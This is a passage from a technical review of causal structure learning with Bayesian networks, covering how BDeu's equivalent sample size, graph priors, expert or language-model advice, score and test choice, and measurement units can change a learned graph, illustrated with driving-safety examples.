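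Suzuki's example has 12 records and four unnamed variables. Suppose they describe a car with two sensors, a mismatch light that comes on when exactly one sensor detects an object, and a flag that is set when both do. Each combination of sensor readings occurs three times. The two sensors determine the light, so the flag adds no information about it. But Scutari calculates that, with α = 1, the light's part of the score is 0.0326 with the two sensors as its causes and 0.0441 with the flag as a third. Suzuki proves that the three-cause version scores higher for every positive α. In a simpler case, two warning lights both stay off on all five recorded drives. They still get an arrow between them, because the score at α = 1 is 0.0809 with the arrow and 0.0605 without.

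This happens because adding the flag weakens the prior. The sensors have four combinations of readings. Adding the flag makes eight, but only four of them ever occur. Half of the imaginary records go to the combinations that never occur, where they don't affect the predictions, so the prior for the other four is half as strong. That prior pulls every prediction towards 50%, but the light is perfectly predictable, so weakening the prior raises the score.

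The bias can also go the other way. Scutari alters the data so that, for each combination of sensor readings, the light has one value twice and the other once. The flag still adds no information, but including it now reduces the score by a factor of about ten. In both examples, the two graphs capture the same information from the data, but BDeu ranks them in opposite orders.

Suzuki argues that people who chose this prior might change their minds once they knew its consequences. This responds to the objection that a prior expresses someone's belief, so nobody can reject it on general grounds. Jeffreys' prior, an alternative, puts half an imaginary record in every cell, however many cells there are, and does not reward useless causes in this way.

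### Choosing α, or replacing it

The easiest precaution is to check how fragile the graph is. Silander and colleagues recommend adding, deleting or reversing one arrow at a time in the learned graph and scoring the results at several values of α. This check would immediately show that the breast cancer arrow is fragile, but it could miss a very different graph that scores just as well.

A more principled approach is to treat α as unknown and average over it. Silander and colleagues did this with equal weight on values from 1 to 100. The analyst must then choose a prior for α instead of a single value. They also considered the calculation impossible in practice with 30 or more variables.

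They also chose α and the graph together to make the data as probable as possible. The best α ranged from 2 to 51, and on all 20 data sets this method picked the same graph as averaging did. Steck found a shortcut: learn a graph with BIC, calculate a good α for it from an approximate formula, learn the graph again, and repeat. This converged within five rounds on all 20 data sets. The formula gives a small α if the data are skewed or the variables are strongly related, and this α depends little on the number of records.

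These methods choose the α that best predicts the data, which may not be the α that best recovers the true graph. In 53 of 60 simulation settings, Scutari got closer to the true graph with α = 1 than with the α from Steck's method. The difference between predicting the data and recovering the graph may explain why Silander and colleagues found α = 1 slightly too small, while Ueno recommends it, especially for sparse data.

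Another option is to change the score so that α matters less. Ueno proposes NIP-BIC, which drops the most sensitive part of BDeu and simplifies the rest to

Σ (N_ijk + a_ijk) · log[ (N_ijk + a_ijk) / (N_ij + a_ij) ] − ½ · K · log(N + α),

where the sum runs over all cells, a_ijk is the number of imaginary records in a cell, a_ij is their total for that combination of causes, K is the number of probabilities to estimate and N is the number of real records. Ueno compared the two scores on small networks of yes-or-no variables, searching every possible graph. The table shows how often each found the correct one in 100 trials.

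| Probabilities in the true network | Score | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly skewed, 200 records | BDeu | 3 | 41 | 84 | 50 | 0 |
| | NIP-BIC | 91 | 91 | 92 | 95 | 20 |
| Mixed, 200 records | BDeu | 10 | 37 | 80 | 47 | 0 |
| | NIP-BIC | 82 | 82 | 82 | 86 | 40 |
| Nearly uniform, 1,000 records | BDeu | 0 | 1 | 8 | 29 | 51 |
| | NIP-BIC | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 10 |

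NIP-BIC is much less sensitive to α, at least up to 10. Its main weakness is that it misses arrows. On the nearly uniform network it was right in at most 13 trials, while BDeu with a large α reached 51. On the mixed network with only 50 records, NIP-BIC at α = 1 missed 153 arrows over the 100 trials. Ordinary BIC missed 21 but added 459 wrong ones, so it was hardly a better choice. A score that tends to miss arrows is a worrying choice for a safety argument that relies on the absence of an arrow, even if the score is stable.

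Scutari's alternative, BDs, keeps the BDeu formula but gives imaginary records only to combinations of causes that occur in the data. In both versions of the mismatch-light example, the graphs with and without the flag then get equal scores, so a search cannot raise the score by adding the flag. However, BDs can give different scores to graphs in the same equivalence class. In Scutari's example with seven records, one variable never changes. An arrow from the constant variable to the other variable scores 0.0009, and the reverse arrow scores 0.0006. Nothing in the data supports either direction, but a careless reader could take the higher-scoring arrow for a causal finding.

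Some scores do not use α. *Quotient Normalized Maximum Likelihood Criterion for Learning Bayesian Network Structures* presents one that needs no explicit prior on the probabilities. It assigns the same value to every graph in an equivalence class, and on 20 data sets it produced simple graphs that predicted well.

### Priors on the graph itself

A Bayesian analysis needs a prior on which graph is true, as well as the prior discussed so far on the probabilities attached to a graph. Most analysts give every graph the same probability. This favors graphs with many arrows, because there are far more of them than graphs with few. According to Scutari's approximation, a uniform prior on the graphs of 20 variables implies that, on average, about 100 of the 190 possible links are present before any data are considered.

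A uniform prior over equivalence classes differs from a uniform prior over graphs. Suzuki notes that three variables allow 25 graphs in 11 classes. The class in which every pair is linked has six members, and the class with no arrows has one. If all graphs are equally probable, these two classes have prior probabilities of 24% and 4%. If all classes are equally probable, each has 9%. The uniform prior over graphs also makes the class containing a chain and its equivalent forks three times as probable as the class containing a collider with the same links, because the first class has three members and the second has one. The choice between these two priors affects anyone who adds up probabilities over whole classes, for example to say how likely two variables are to have a direct link, but not someone who only reports the graph with the highest BDeu score.

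Scutari combines BDs with a graph prior that makes arrows less likely. In a search that changes one arrow at a time, the uniform prior treats an arrow one way, an arrow the other way and no arrow as equally probable, so the prior chance of an arrow between two variables is two-thirds. Scutari's marginal uniform prior reduces this to a half. Scutari tested the combination on ten known networks, with six sample sizes for each. In 59 of the 60 settings at α = 1, and 58 at α = 10, its graphs needed fewer changes to match the true ones than those learned using BDeu with a uniform prior. The improvement seems to come more from the graph prior than from BDs. However, all ten networks are sparse, which favours any prior that discourages arrows. The combination was also not significantly better at predicting new data.

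### Reporting a posterior instead of one graph

A strict Bayesian might say that analysts create this problem themselves. They should fix the prior before seeing the data and report a posterior probability for every graph, not just name the most probable one. Silander and colleagues accept that this is philosophically sound but say it is hard to do fully because there are so many graphs.

If we compare only the two graphs in the example and consider them equally likely beforehand, the one with the breast cancer arrow has a posterior probability of 48% at α = 1.00 and just over 50% at α = 1.02. The probability barely changed, and the arrow appeared suddenly only because the analyst had to pick one graph from a near tie.

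The posterior is less helpful for the 100 drives with two unrelated faults, where the probability of an arrow is 14% at α = 1, 49% at α = 10 and 97% at α = 100. Steck expected this kind of effect and warned that anyone who averages over graphs must choose the prior with great care. An engineer who reports a 97% probability for an arrow therefore also needs to report α and the probability at other reasonable values of α.

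## How far do experts and language models decide the graph?

The equivalent sample size α expresses a belief about probabilities. An analyst can also supply beliefs about the arrows, for example that fog can cause a sensor dropout but not the reverse. These beliefs may come from physics, an expert or, increasingly, a language model. The analyst can use them to choose between graphs in the same equivalence class, which independence patterns can't distinguish. Those patterns therefore can't reveal the mistake if the belief is wrong.

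### From a forbidden arrow to a whole prior network

The table shows the main ways to give an algorithm beliefs about arrows.

| What the analyst supplies | In the driving example | What the data can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A required arrow | Fog → dropout | Nothing about this arrow |
| A forbidden link | None between fog and collision | Nothing about this link |
| A time order | Fog, dropout, late braking, collision | Which links exist, but not their direction |
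| A starting graph | An expert's sketch | Everything, though the search may stop near the sketch |
| An edge probability | 90% for fog → dropout | Whether the link exists, given enough data |
| A prior network with a weight | An expert's full graph and probabilities | The same, at a speed that depends on the weight |

Small differences in how software handles these beliefs can matter. *The impact of prior knowledge on causal structure learning* (Constantinou, Guo and Kitson, 2021) reports that forbidding an edge in the Tetrad software rules out both directions, while the equivalent list in bnlearn rules out only one. The paper also describes two options that can add arrows with little support in the data. One gives every variable at least one connection by adding the arrows that lower the score least. The other weakens the complexity penalty for a chosen variable, such as collision, so that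 it has more causes in the learned graph.

Under Bayes' rule, an edge probability adds the logarithm of the prior odds to the score. In the 1,000 drives, if dropout is already a cause of late braking, adding an arrow from fog raises the log-likelihood by about 53. BIC subtracts about 7 for the two extra probabilities, leaving a gain of 46. An expert who gives the arrow a 10% chance lowers that gain by only 2.2, so the arrow stays. With 100 drives in the same proportions, the gain would be about 0.7, and the same expert would remove the arrow. Forbidding the arrow would remove it in both cases.

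More data can't overrule an expert's preference between graphs in the same equivalence class, because BIC gives them all the same score. An expert who leans 51 to 49 towards fog → dropout therefore decides the direction of that arrow in the highest-scoring graph, however many drives the data include.

An expert can also draw a complete network and say how much it should count. Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering (2013), in *Learning Bayesian Networks*, a paper that dates from 1994, express the weight N′ as the number of records that the expert's experience is worth. The score then gives each cell N′ times the probability it has in the expert's network. BDeu is the special case in which that network makes every combination of values equally likely, and N′ is then α. They describe N′ as a "gain control": the smaller it is, the faster the score comes to favour graphs that differ from the expert's.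 A separate prior on the graph itself is

P(G) ∝ κ^δ,

where δ is the number of differences between the two graphs' lists of causes and κ is a number between 0 and 1. A reversed arrow counts as two differences.

Heckerman and colleagues tested the method on a medical network called Alarm, using only 100 simulated records and prior networks with deliberate errors. When the prior network was exactly right, giving it more weight improved the results. When it had errors, an intermediate weight worked best. At one error level, they added four arrows, deleted two, reversed up to four and disturbed the probabilities. The best weight was 16, and the learned network's distance from the truth (its cross-entropy) was 1.6, compared with 13.6 for a network with no arrows. Even faulty knowledge was very useful with so few records. But they found the best weight by comparing the results with the true network,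 which an engineer does not have.

### One piece of advice can direct several arrows

In the driving example, suppose an expert correctly requires fog → dropout and dropout → late braking. These two statements are enough to direct all four plain lines and recover the true graph. Fog must point to late braking, because the reverse would create a loop, and late braking must point to collision, because the reverse would create a new collider.

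Mistakes spread in the same way. If someone enters the arrow between late braking and collision backwards, late braking has to point to both fog and dropout to avoid new colliders. Three of the four arrows are then wrong, but the graph still fits the records as well as the true one.

Constantinou and colleagues tested seven kinds of advice on six networks, with between 100 and 1 million records. Advice generally mattered less as the number of records grew, although some kinds mattered more. All the advice came from the true graph and was therefore always correct, so the study did not measure how much wrong advice hurts.

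### The constraint matrix in the lane-change study

The lane-change graph of Manzour and colleagues has 47 variables describing the traffic and one for the manoeuvre. A constraint matrix has an entry for every possible arrow. The algorithm cannot learn an arrow whose entry is zero, but no entry forces it to learn one.

Experts ruled out arrows for reasons of time, context and definition. A future manoeuvre can't cause present traffic, and dense traffic can't cause rush hour. Time to collision is calculated from the gap and the relative speed, so they also ruled out arrows from it to either one. The experts consulted a language model through a tool called PyWhy-LLM, but made all the final decisions themselves. For example, they asked it whether traffic density causes rush hour, rush hour causes traffic density, or neither. The model's answer was that rush hour causes traffic density, and the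 experts blocked the arrow from traffic density to rush hour.

The data could still have contradicted parts of the graph. For instance, the algorithm could have drawn an arrow from rush hour straight to the manoeuvre, but it connected the two only through traffic density. Other features were certain in advance. Manzour and colleagues begin their check of the graph's plausibility by noting that no arrow leaves the manoeuvre, but the matrix had forbidden all such arrows. Time to collision is calculated from gap and relative speed, so finding links from these two variables to it is little evidence of how people drive.

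The definition rule also hides feedback. Drivers brake when the time to collision gets short, and this changes the gap. The graph can't represent this feedback because it has no separate variables for successive moments, and the matrix removes any arrow that might have been a sign of it. Manzour and colleagues report no run without the matrix, so readers can't tell which arrows the algorithm would have found on its own.

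### How good is a language model's advice?

Mohsin, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?*, compared a language model's advice with coin flips. They simulated 500 or 2,000 records from each of five standard networks and ran two algorithms on them, PC and a score-based method called BOSS. When the algorithm left a link's direction open, they asked Claude Opus 4.5 ten times which variable causes the other, balancing the order of the two names. They accepted an arrow if at least six answers agreed and it was compatible with the arrows already accepted.

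The model's advice raised the F1 score for arrows, where 1 is perfect, by an average of 0.19. Choosing directions by coin flip raised it by 0.10, presumably because an undirected line earns no credit and a random arrow is often right. The model's knowledge therefore added only about 0.08 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.15). Without the coin flips for comparison, that contribution would have seemed more than twice as large.

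The order of the proposals also mattered, even though it has no causal meaning. Each accepted arrow limits which later ones are possible, so the earlier of two conflicting proposals is kept. When Mohsin and colleagues reversed the order, the accuracy of the graph changed in 27 of 95 matched cases, although the average F1 score fell by only 0.02.

They also altered the questions. With the correct names and descriptions, the model gave the right direction in 89% of requests about variables that were linked. This fell to 87% when they left out the name of the benchmark, 82% when they made the variables anonymous, and 55% when they attached descriptions to the wrong variables. In that last condition, the model declined to answer more often, but it also gave the wrong direction in 20% of requests, up from 7%. Poor documentation can therefore put wrong arrows into a graph as well as leave gaps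 in it.

A few wrong answers can eliminate the true graph if the algorithm has to satisfy all of them. In a separate experiment on three networks, Mohsin and colleagues started with the exact equivalence class, so the true graph was always among the candidates. They then kept only the graphs that agreed with every majority answer. The true graph always survived on the smallest network but never on the other two. Allowing up to four disagreements kept the true graph every time, but it reduced the number of candidates on only one network, from 336 to about 103. When they learned the candidates from data instead, the true graph was among them in only 3 of 80 tasks, so in the other 77 no advice about which candidates to keep could have recovered it.

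A safety engineer might want a guarantee that, on average, no more than 10% of the accepted arrows are wrong. The study's method needs at least 205 independent test graphs to give that guarantee, even if the model makes no mistakes on any of them. A tighter calculation reduces this to 39, but the study had ten.

### Has the model seen the answer before?

The five networks in that study are public benchmarks, and a language model may have read about them during training. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving a model only a dataset's name and its list of variables. The model reproduced every arrow in three small benchmarks, including Asia, a network about lung disease, but none in four more recently published graphs. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh, Kurapath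 and Melkote, 2026) found signs of memorisation even when models only had to predict how well discovery algorithms would perform.

In the same study by Srivastava and colleagues, a method using only a language model had an F1 score of 0.93 on Asia but 0.54 on a new graph about Alzheimer's disease. Using the model's graph as a prior for PC raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop from 0.93, because the Alzheimer's graph is also harder. Its five experts disagreed substantially, and it contains every arrow that at least two of them supported. A high score on it would show that a method agrees with experts, which is weaker than showing that it finds the true causes.

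Descriptions of the variables can also reveal part of the graph. Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, described the variables in Asia at three levels of detail. GPT-4.1-mini's score rose from 0.29 with names alone to 0.84 with the fullest descriptions, but these included hints from which a reader could reconstruct part of the graph. Most of the models also proposed too many links. Several drew an arrow straight from smoking to breathlessness, although the descriptions placed disease between the two. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) uses descriptions that a language model wrote from the true graph, and acknowledges that they contain more information than realistic documentation would.

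Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* that prompts containing the true answer partly explain the good results in much of this literature. They want language models to play no part in deciding whether an arrow exists or which way it points. One of their reasons is that these models learn which words follow which rather than what causes what. This reason is weaker than it seems, because a model that only repeats textbook statements about fog can still be correct.

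Their objection to adding a language model's belief to a score is stronger. Adding the logarithm of a prior to a log-likelihood is ordinary Bayesian practice, but the prior has to be a real probability. Patel and colleagues asked language models separately how likely an arrow was to exist and how likely it was not to, and the two answers often didn't add up to one. Wu and colleagues would instead use the language model to guide the search and the score to judge the graphs. That limits the harm from bad advice, but it also loses the main benefit of good advice, which is choosing between equivalent graphs that the score can't distinguish.

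*PRCD-MAP* (2026) presents a method that learns how much weight to give a prior. Priors from a language model improved its ranking of possible arrows on two datasets with meaningful variable names, by 0.067 and 0.089 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A third dataset had anonymous variables, so its priors came from correlations and similar statistics. These improved the ranking by 0.002, as one would expect if they mostly repeat what is already in the data.

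### Counting the expert twice

A safety case can also count an expert's belief twice. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that fog causes dropout and not the reverse. If the records can't distinguish between the two, the figure should stay at 80% however many drives are recorded. But the safety case might cite the expert's judgement and then, as separate support, a learned graph that has the arrow because the expert put it there. A reader who treats the two as independent evidence will multiply odds of 4 to 1 by odds of 4 to 1 and arrive at 94%. If the expert required the arrow, the graph won't show any doubt about it.

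The arrow may still be well supported. A test in a fog chamber is better evidence for fog → dropout than anything an algorithm could find in driving logs. The safety case should then cite the test rather than the graph.

To separate the data's support for the graph from the constraint's, the analyst can rerun the algorithm with only the constraint removed and report which edges remain. In the driving example, given enough drives, adding a time order to PC turns its four plain lines into arrows. The data therefore support the four links and the absence of the other two, while all the directions come from the time order. If there are several constraints, the analyst can also remove them one at a time, since each may direct arrows elsewhere in the graph. If a language model gave the advice, the analyst needs two more runs, one with coin flips in place of its answers and one with its proposals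 in reverse order.

An edge that disappears in the rerun may still be real, because there may be too little data to detect it. A forbidden arrow that appears needs more attention. If every graph in the learned equivalence class has an arrow from collision to fog, the arrow is clearly wrong, and a hidden common cause or a log that kept only certain drives may have produced it. Forbidding the arrow removes it from the graph but doesn't fix the underlying problem, which may also have distorted other arrows that look plausible.

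## How much depends on the score, the test and the units of measurement?

An analyst who supplies no beliefs about the arrows still has to decide how much evidence an arrow needs, by setting the penalty for extra arrows in a score-based method or the significance threshold in PC. With some methods, the direction of an arrow also depends on the units of measurement, which have nothing to do with causes.

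### AIC, BIC and K2

Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 drives took place at night. The car braked late on 83 of these (16.6%) and on 63 of the 500 daytime drives (12.6%). Adding an arrow from night to late braking raises the log-likelihood, which measures fit, by 1.61. It also adds one probability to estimate, because late braking now has separate rates for night and day. Whether the arrow is worth adding depends on the score:

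| Score | How it limits extra arrows | Change in log score |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | Subtracts 1 per probability | +0.61 |
| BIC | Subtracts half the log of the number of records per probability, here 3.45 | −1.85 |
| K2 | Puts one imaginary record in every cell | −1.29 |
| BDeu, α = 1 | Divides one imaginary record among all the cells | −2.05 |

Only AIC (Akaike's information criterion) includes the arrow. If the difference between night and day is real, AIC needs about 620 drives at these rates to detect it, and BIC needs about 2,400. If it isn't real, AIC is more likely to be wrong. For two unrelated yes-or-no variables, AIC adds a false arrow about 16% of the time, however many records there are. BIC does so about 3% of the time with 100 records, 0.9% with 1,000 and 0.2% with 10,000. *Learning the structure of Bayesian Networks via the bootstrap* (2017) remarks that BIC is consistent and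 AIC is not, and these error rates show what that means in practice.

K2 is a Bayesian score like BDeu. It has no α to choose, but it can give different scores to equivalent graphs. Here, the graph in which late braking causes night scores twice as high as the one in which night causes late braking. The factor of two comes only from the group sizes, because (501 × 501)/(147 × 855) = 2.0. K2 is therefore safest when the analyst already knows the causal order of the variables, which the K2 search algorithm requires anyway.

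### The same data and search with different scores

*Empirical evaluation of scoring functions for Bayesian network model selection* (Liu, Malone and Yuan, 2012) isolates the effect of the score by using a search that always finds the highest-scoring graph. The data were simulated from 13 reference networks at 18 sample sizes between 200 and 10,000 records. For five of the networks, the table shows the average number of changes needed to turn the learned equivalence class into the true one. It includes fNML, a score that has no α and penalises a model according to how easily it could fit any data at all.

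| Reference network | Variables | AIC | BIC | fNML | BDeu, best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 20 | 21.83 | 0.44 | 2.94 | 3.72 |
| Congressional voting | 17 | 14.61 | 1.11 | 2.50 | 1.28 |
| Vehicle silhouettes | 19 | 0.72 | 1.11 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Nursery | 9 | 3.61 | 4.94 | 9.22 | 4.39 |
| Heart (Statlog) | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

BIC was best or equal best on eight of the 13 networks, even though BDeu had the advantage of an α chosen by comparison with the true network. But Liu and colleagues had learned the reference networks from real data using BIC itself, under its other name, MDL, so every arrow in them had already been strong enough to overcome BIC's penalty. They report similar results with reference networks made using other scores. Even so, a test like this provides little evidence about weak causes, which are the ones BIC is most likely to miss.

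The differences are largest when there are few records. *Quotient Normalized Maximum Likelihood Criterion for Learning Bayesian Network Structures* also uses an exact search, and compares its own score, qNML, with three others. With 62 records from a heart disease data set, the average learned network had 47 parameters under BIC, 404 under qNML, 1,433 under fNML and 34,381 under BDeu with α = 1, which is far too many to estimate from 62 patients. The order can change, though. With 126 records from the Balance data, BDeu gave the smallest network, with 20 parameters, and qNML the largest, with 611.

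No score was best at everything. BIC did well at recovering known networks from very small samples, but partly because it returned an almost empty graph, which has few errors when the true graph has few arrows. BIC's networks usually gave the best predictions on new data when they were learned from a small data set, and the worst when they were learned from a large one.

BIC is also less reliable when variables have many causes. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, simulated 1,000 records from networks of 50 variables and learned graphs with FLOP, a recent algorithm that searches for the best BIC score. Errors rose rapidly as they added arrows to the true graph. A better search would not have solved the problem, because the true graph no longer had the best score. Their explanation is that when a variable has many causes, each one's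 separate contribution tends to be smaller and harder to detect.

### How the significance threshold shapes the graph

In PC, the significance threshold serves the same purpose as the penalty. The difference between night and day has a p-value of 0.07, so a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the two variables were unrelated. PC therefore deletes the link at the usual threshold of 0.05 and keeps it at 0.10. For a single pair of yes-or-no variables, using AIC is equivalent to setting the threshold at 0.16, and using BIC with 1,000 records is equivalent to setting it at 0.009.

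A higher significance threshold leaves more links in the graph. The lane-change study had 48 variables and so 1,128 pairs. If all the pairs were unrelated, PC's first round would leave about 56 false links at a threshold of 0.05 and 11 at 0.01. Later rounds would remove some of these, but each further test is another chance to delete a true link. If the tests were independent and each had a 90% chance of detecting a true link, the link would survive ten of them only 35% of the time.

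A wrong test can also reverse arrows without changing any links. Suppose that five of the 1,000 drives ended in a collision, all after late braking. Four of the five were in fog, and two had a dropout. Fog and collision are clearly associated. Dropout and collision are too, in reality, but with two cases out of five the p-value is about 0.15. PC then does the following:

1. It deletes the link between dropout and collision in the first round and records that no other variable was needed to separate them. The deletion is correct, but the reason is wrong, because they are independent only given late braking.
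2. It deletes the link between fog and collision in the second round, correctly recording late braking as the variable that separates them.
3. It looks for colliders. Because late braking was not needed to separate dropout from collision, PC points both of their arrows at late braking.
4. It directs the remaining lines. Late braking must point to fog, to avoid a new collider, and dropout must point to fog, to avoid a loop.

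In the finished graph, collisions cause late braking and late braking causes fog. It has the right four links, but three of the arrows are backwards. At a threshold of 0.20, PC would have kept the link between dropout and collision until the second round, deleted it for the right reason, and returned the correct four links without arrows. In a graph of 50 engine sensors, a reader might mistake the same error for a discovery.

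### Limits of independence tests

The type of test matters as well as the threshold. Many analysts use partial correlation, which measures only straight-line relationships. Kugler and colleagues give an example with three variables, X₁ = N₁, X₂ = X₁ + N₂ and X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + N₃, where the N's are independent noise with equal variance. X₂ causes X₃, but the correlation between them is exactly zero because the direct effect cancels the association due to X₁, so a correlation test deletes the link. If the noise is not Gaussian, X₂ and X₃ are still dependent, and a more general test could keep the link with enough data.

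Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no conditional independence test works on all data if the conditioning variable is continuous. If a test wrongly reports dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data, then it also detects real dependence at most 5% of the time, however strong the dependence is and however many records there are. It is therefore no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

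No two records have exactly the same value of a continuous variable, so to test whether dropout and late braking are independent given visibility in metres, we have to compare drives with similar visibility. But the relationship might change so sharply with visibility that even drives with very similar visibility are not comparable. To rule this out, we have to assume that the relationship is reasonably smooth. We don't need this assumption if there is no conditioning variable, or if it has only a few values, because then we can test within each one.

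Recording fog as yes or no therefore avoids the theorem, but it omits how thick the fog is. Thicker fog causes more dropouts and more late braking, so the two would be associated among the foggy drives even if neither affected the other. A valid test would then keep a false link between them.

Shah and Peters propose a test that makes the assumption easier to judge. It predicts each of the two variables from the conditioning variable and then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid if the predictions are good enough, which statisticians are used to assessing. It can miss some kinds of dependence because it detects only correlated errors.

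Conditional independence tests tend to become less reliable as the number of conditioning variables grows. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) measured how often three tests wrongly reported dependence in samples of 100 and 500 records, with the nominal error rate set at 5%. They warn that the true error rate is generally unknown on real data, so a threshold of 0.05 does not guarantee a 5% error rate.

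### When changing the units reverses an arrow

The least-squares score in NOTEARS adds up the variance that the graph leaves unexplained. Suppose X has variance 1 and causes Y, which equals X plus independent noise with variance 1, so Y has variance 2. The graph X → Y leaves all of X's variance unexplained, which is 1, and the noise in Y, which is another 1, for a total of 2. The graph Y → X leaves all of Y's variance unexplained, which is 2, and 0.5 of X's variance after predicting X from Y, for a total of 2.5. The method picks the graph with the lower total, so it correctly chooses X → Y.

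Now suppose that X is a distance, recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres. The numbers are ten times larger, so the variance of X is 100. The total for X → Y is now 100 + 1 = 101, and for Y → X it is 2 + 50 = 52. The arrow flips, although only the unit of X has changed.

With two variables, the least-squares score always favours an arrow from the one with the smaller variance to the one with the larger. BIC for Gaussian data avoids this because it adds the logarithms of the unexplained variances. In centimetres, the sums for the two directions are log 1 + log 1 and log 2 + log 0.5, both zero. In millimetres, they are log 100 + log 1 and log 2 + log 50, which are also equal, so BIC favours neither direction in either case. The least-squares score favours one because it implicitly treats the noise in every variable as having the same variance. If that were true in the units used, the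 direction would be justified, but an engineer rarely has a reason to believe it.

Measuring every variable in the same unit doesn't solve the problem. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the darts land from the target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the cause may well have a larger variance than the effect.

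### Sorting variables by variance

NOTEARS and similar methods did surprisingly well on simulated benchmarks, given how fragile the least-squares score is. Reisach and colleagues explain this by how researchers simulate the data. They typically give each arrow a random strength between 0.5 and 2, positive or negative, and add noise of similar size to every variable. Each variable then gets variance from its causes as well as from its own noise, so variance tends to grow from causes to effects.

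They measure this pattern with varsortability, which is roughly the share of cause-and-effect pairs, including indirect ones, in which the effect has the larger variance. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 is the value expected by chance. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations.

To show how much an algorithm can learn from this pattern, they wrote a deliberately simple one that sorts the variables by variance, then uses regression to decide which of the earlier variables cause each later one. It performed as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM, a related method. When they standardised the data by rescaling every variable to a variance of 1, the simple algorithm did no better than using a random order, and NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise also did far worse. PC and other methods that don't depend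 on scale were unaffected. On real measurements of proteins in cells, varsortability was only 0.57, and no method was consistently best.

Newer methods have the same weakness. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 methods under several violated assumptions. Standardising the data was the only change that reliably made the linear methods of this type fail. The table shows the average number of wrong, missing or reversed arrows in graphs of ten variables.

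| Method | Original data | Standardised data |
|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 18.0 |
| GOLEM | 1.4 | 17.5 |
| DAGMA | 1.2 | 17.9 |
| PC | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| GES | 13.8 | 13.8 |

After standardising, the three best methods had error counts closer to a random graph's, about 26, than to their own earlier results. These figures are also optimistic, because Yi and colleagues chose the best settings for each data set and assumed the right direction wherever PC or GES left a line undirected. Methods for nonlinear relationships were less affected. The nonlinear version of NOTEARS went from 12.4 errors to 16.1, while GraN-DAG improved from 12.7 to 10.0. Yi and colleagues also cite work from 2024 showing that a different loss function can make the linear methods independent of scale, so this kind of optimisation does not have to depend on scale.

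### A pattern that survives standardising

Standardising removes the information in the variances, but not every pattern the simulation left in the data. Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, studied R², here the share of a variable's variance that all the other variables can together predict. If variance grows along the causal order while the noise stays about the same size, the noise makes up a shrinking share of it. Later variables therefore tend to have a higher R², and changing the units does not affect this.

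R² does not always increase along the causal order. In a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ where every coefficient and noise variance is 1, the causes of each variable explain 0%, 50% and 67% of its variance, which gives the right order. But R² measures how well each variable can be predicted from its effects as well as its causes. Its values are 50%, 75% and 67%, so sorting by R² would put X₃ before X₂.

The measure of the pattern, R²-sortability, again runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning chance. Reisach and colleagues simulated 1,000 networks of 20 variables, standardised the data, and sorted the variables by R². When R²-sortability was close to 1, this simple method beat PC and did at least as well as a fast version of GES. On the protein data, R²-sortability was 0.82, but every method did poorly. Sorting by R² gave 14.4 errors on average and PC gave 11.4, compared with 17 for a graph with no arrows.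 Reisach and colleagues leave open how common the pattern is in real data.

### Artefact or legitimate assumption?

Some researchers want to remove these patterns from benchmarks. Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, argue that varsortability has no physical meaning because it depends on the units. They also show that earlier attempts to remove the patterns often reversed them. One popular fix, which standardises each variable before generating the next, eliminates varsortability, but in dense graphs R² then tends to fall along the causal order instead of rising. They propose a new way to sample the strengths of the arrows, and expect real data to show a mild version of this reversed pattern. The evidence from real systems is thin. They cite two time series with known causes, one of river flows and one from a laboratory device, which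 were at opposite extremes on both measures.

Kugler and colleagues ask why researchers treat sortability as a flaw in the data but accept other untestable assumptions, such as non-Gaussian noise. If an engineer has good reason to think that variance grows along the causal order in a particular system, using that knowledge is as reasonable as using a known time order. They also argue that the same popular fix replaces one artefact with another, because it restricts arrow strengths to a range where effects are more likely to nearly cancel, which puts methods that rely on faithfulness at a disadvantage.

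Their own simulations include a different artefact. FLOP can't distinguish between equivalent graphs, yet it recovered random graphs of 50 variables better than DirectLiNGAM, a scale-independent version of LiNGAM whose assumptions were satisfied. The equivalence classes of random graphs are usually so small that few directions are left to guess. On a simple chain, whose class has 50 members, DirectLiNGAM did better. A method's position on a benchmark may therefore depend on the shape of the simulated graphs, and an engineer can't assume that a real system's graph has the same shape.

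Some researchers now report results separately for different levels of sortability, as *Causal Discovery for Irregularly Time Series with Consistency Guarantees* (2025) does for R². An engineer with real data can't calculate sortability, which requires the true graph, but can multiply one column by ten and run the algorithm again. If an arrow changes direction, its direction depends on the units and is not evidence of a cause. An arrow that stays the same has passed only a weak test, because a method that sorts variables by R² would pass it too.

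## Can the search method, or the order of the columns, change the result?

Changing the units of a column can reverse an arrow. With some widely used algorithms, moving the column to another place in the table can too, even though its position has no meaning. This happens because the program searches for a good graph one step at a time, and when two steps look equally good, it may choose based on which column comes first.

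### Why a search is necessary

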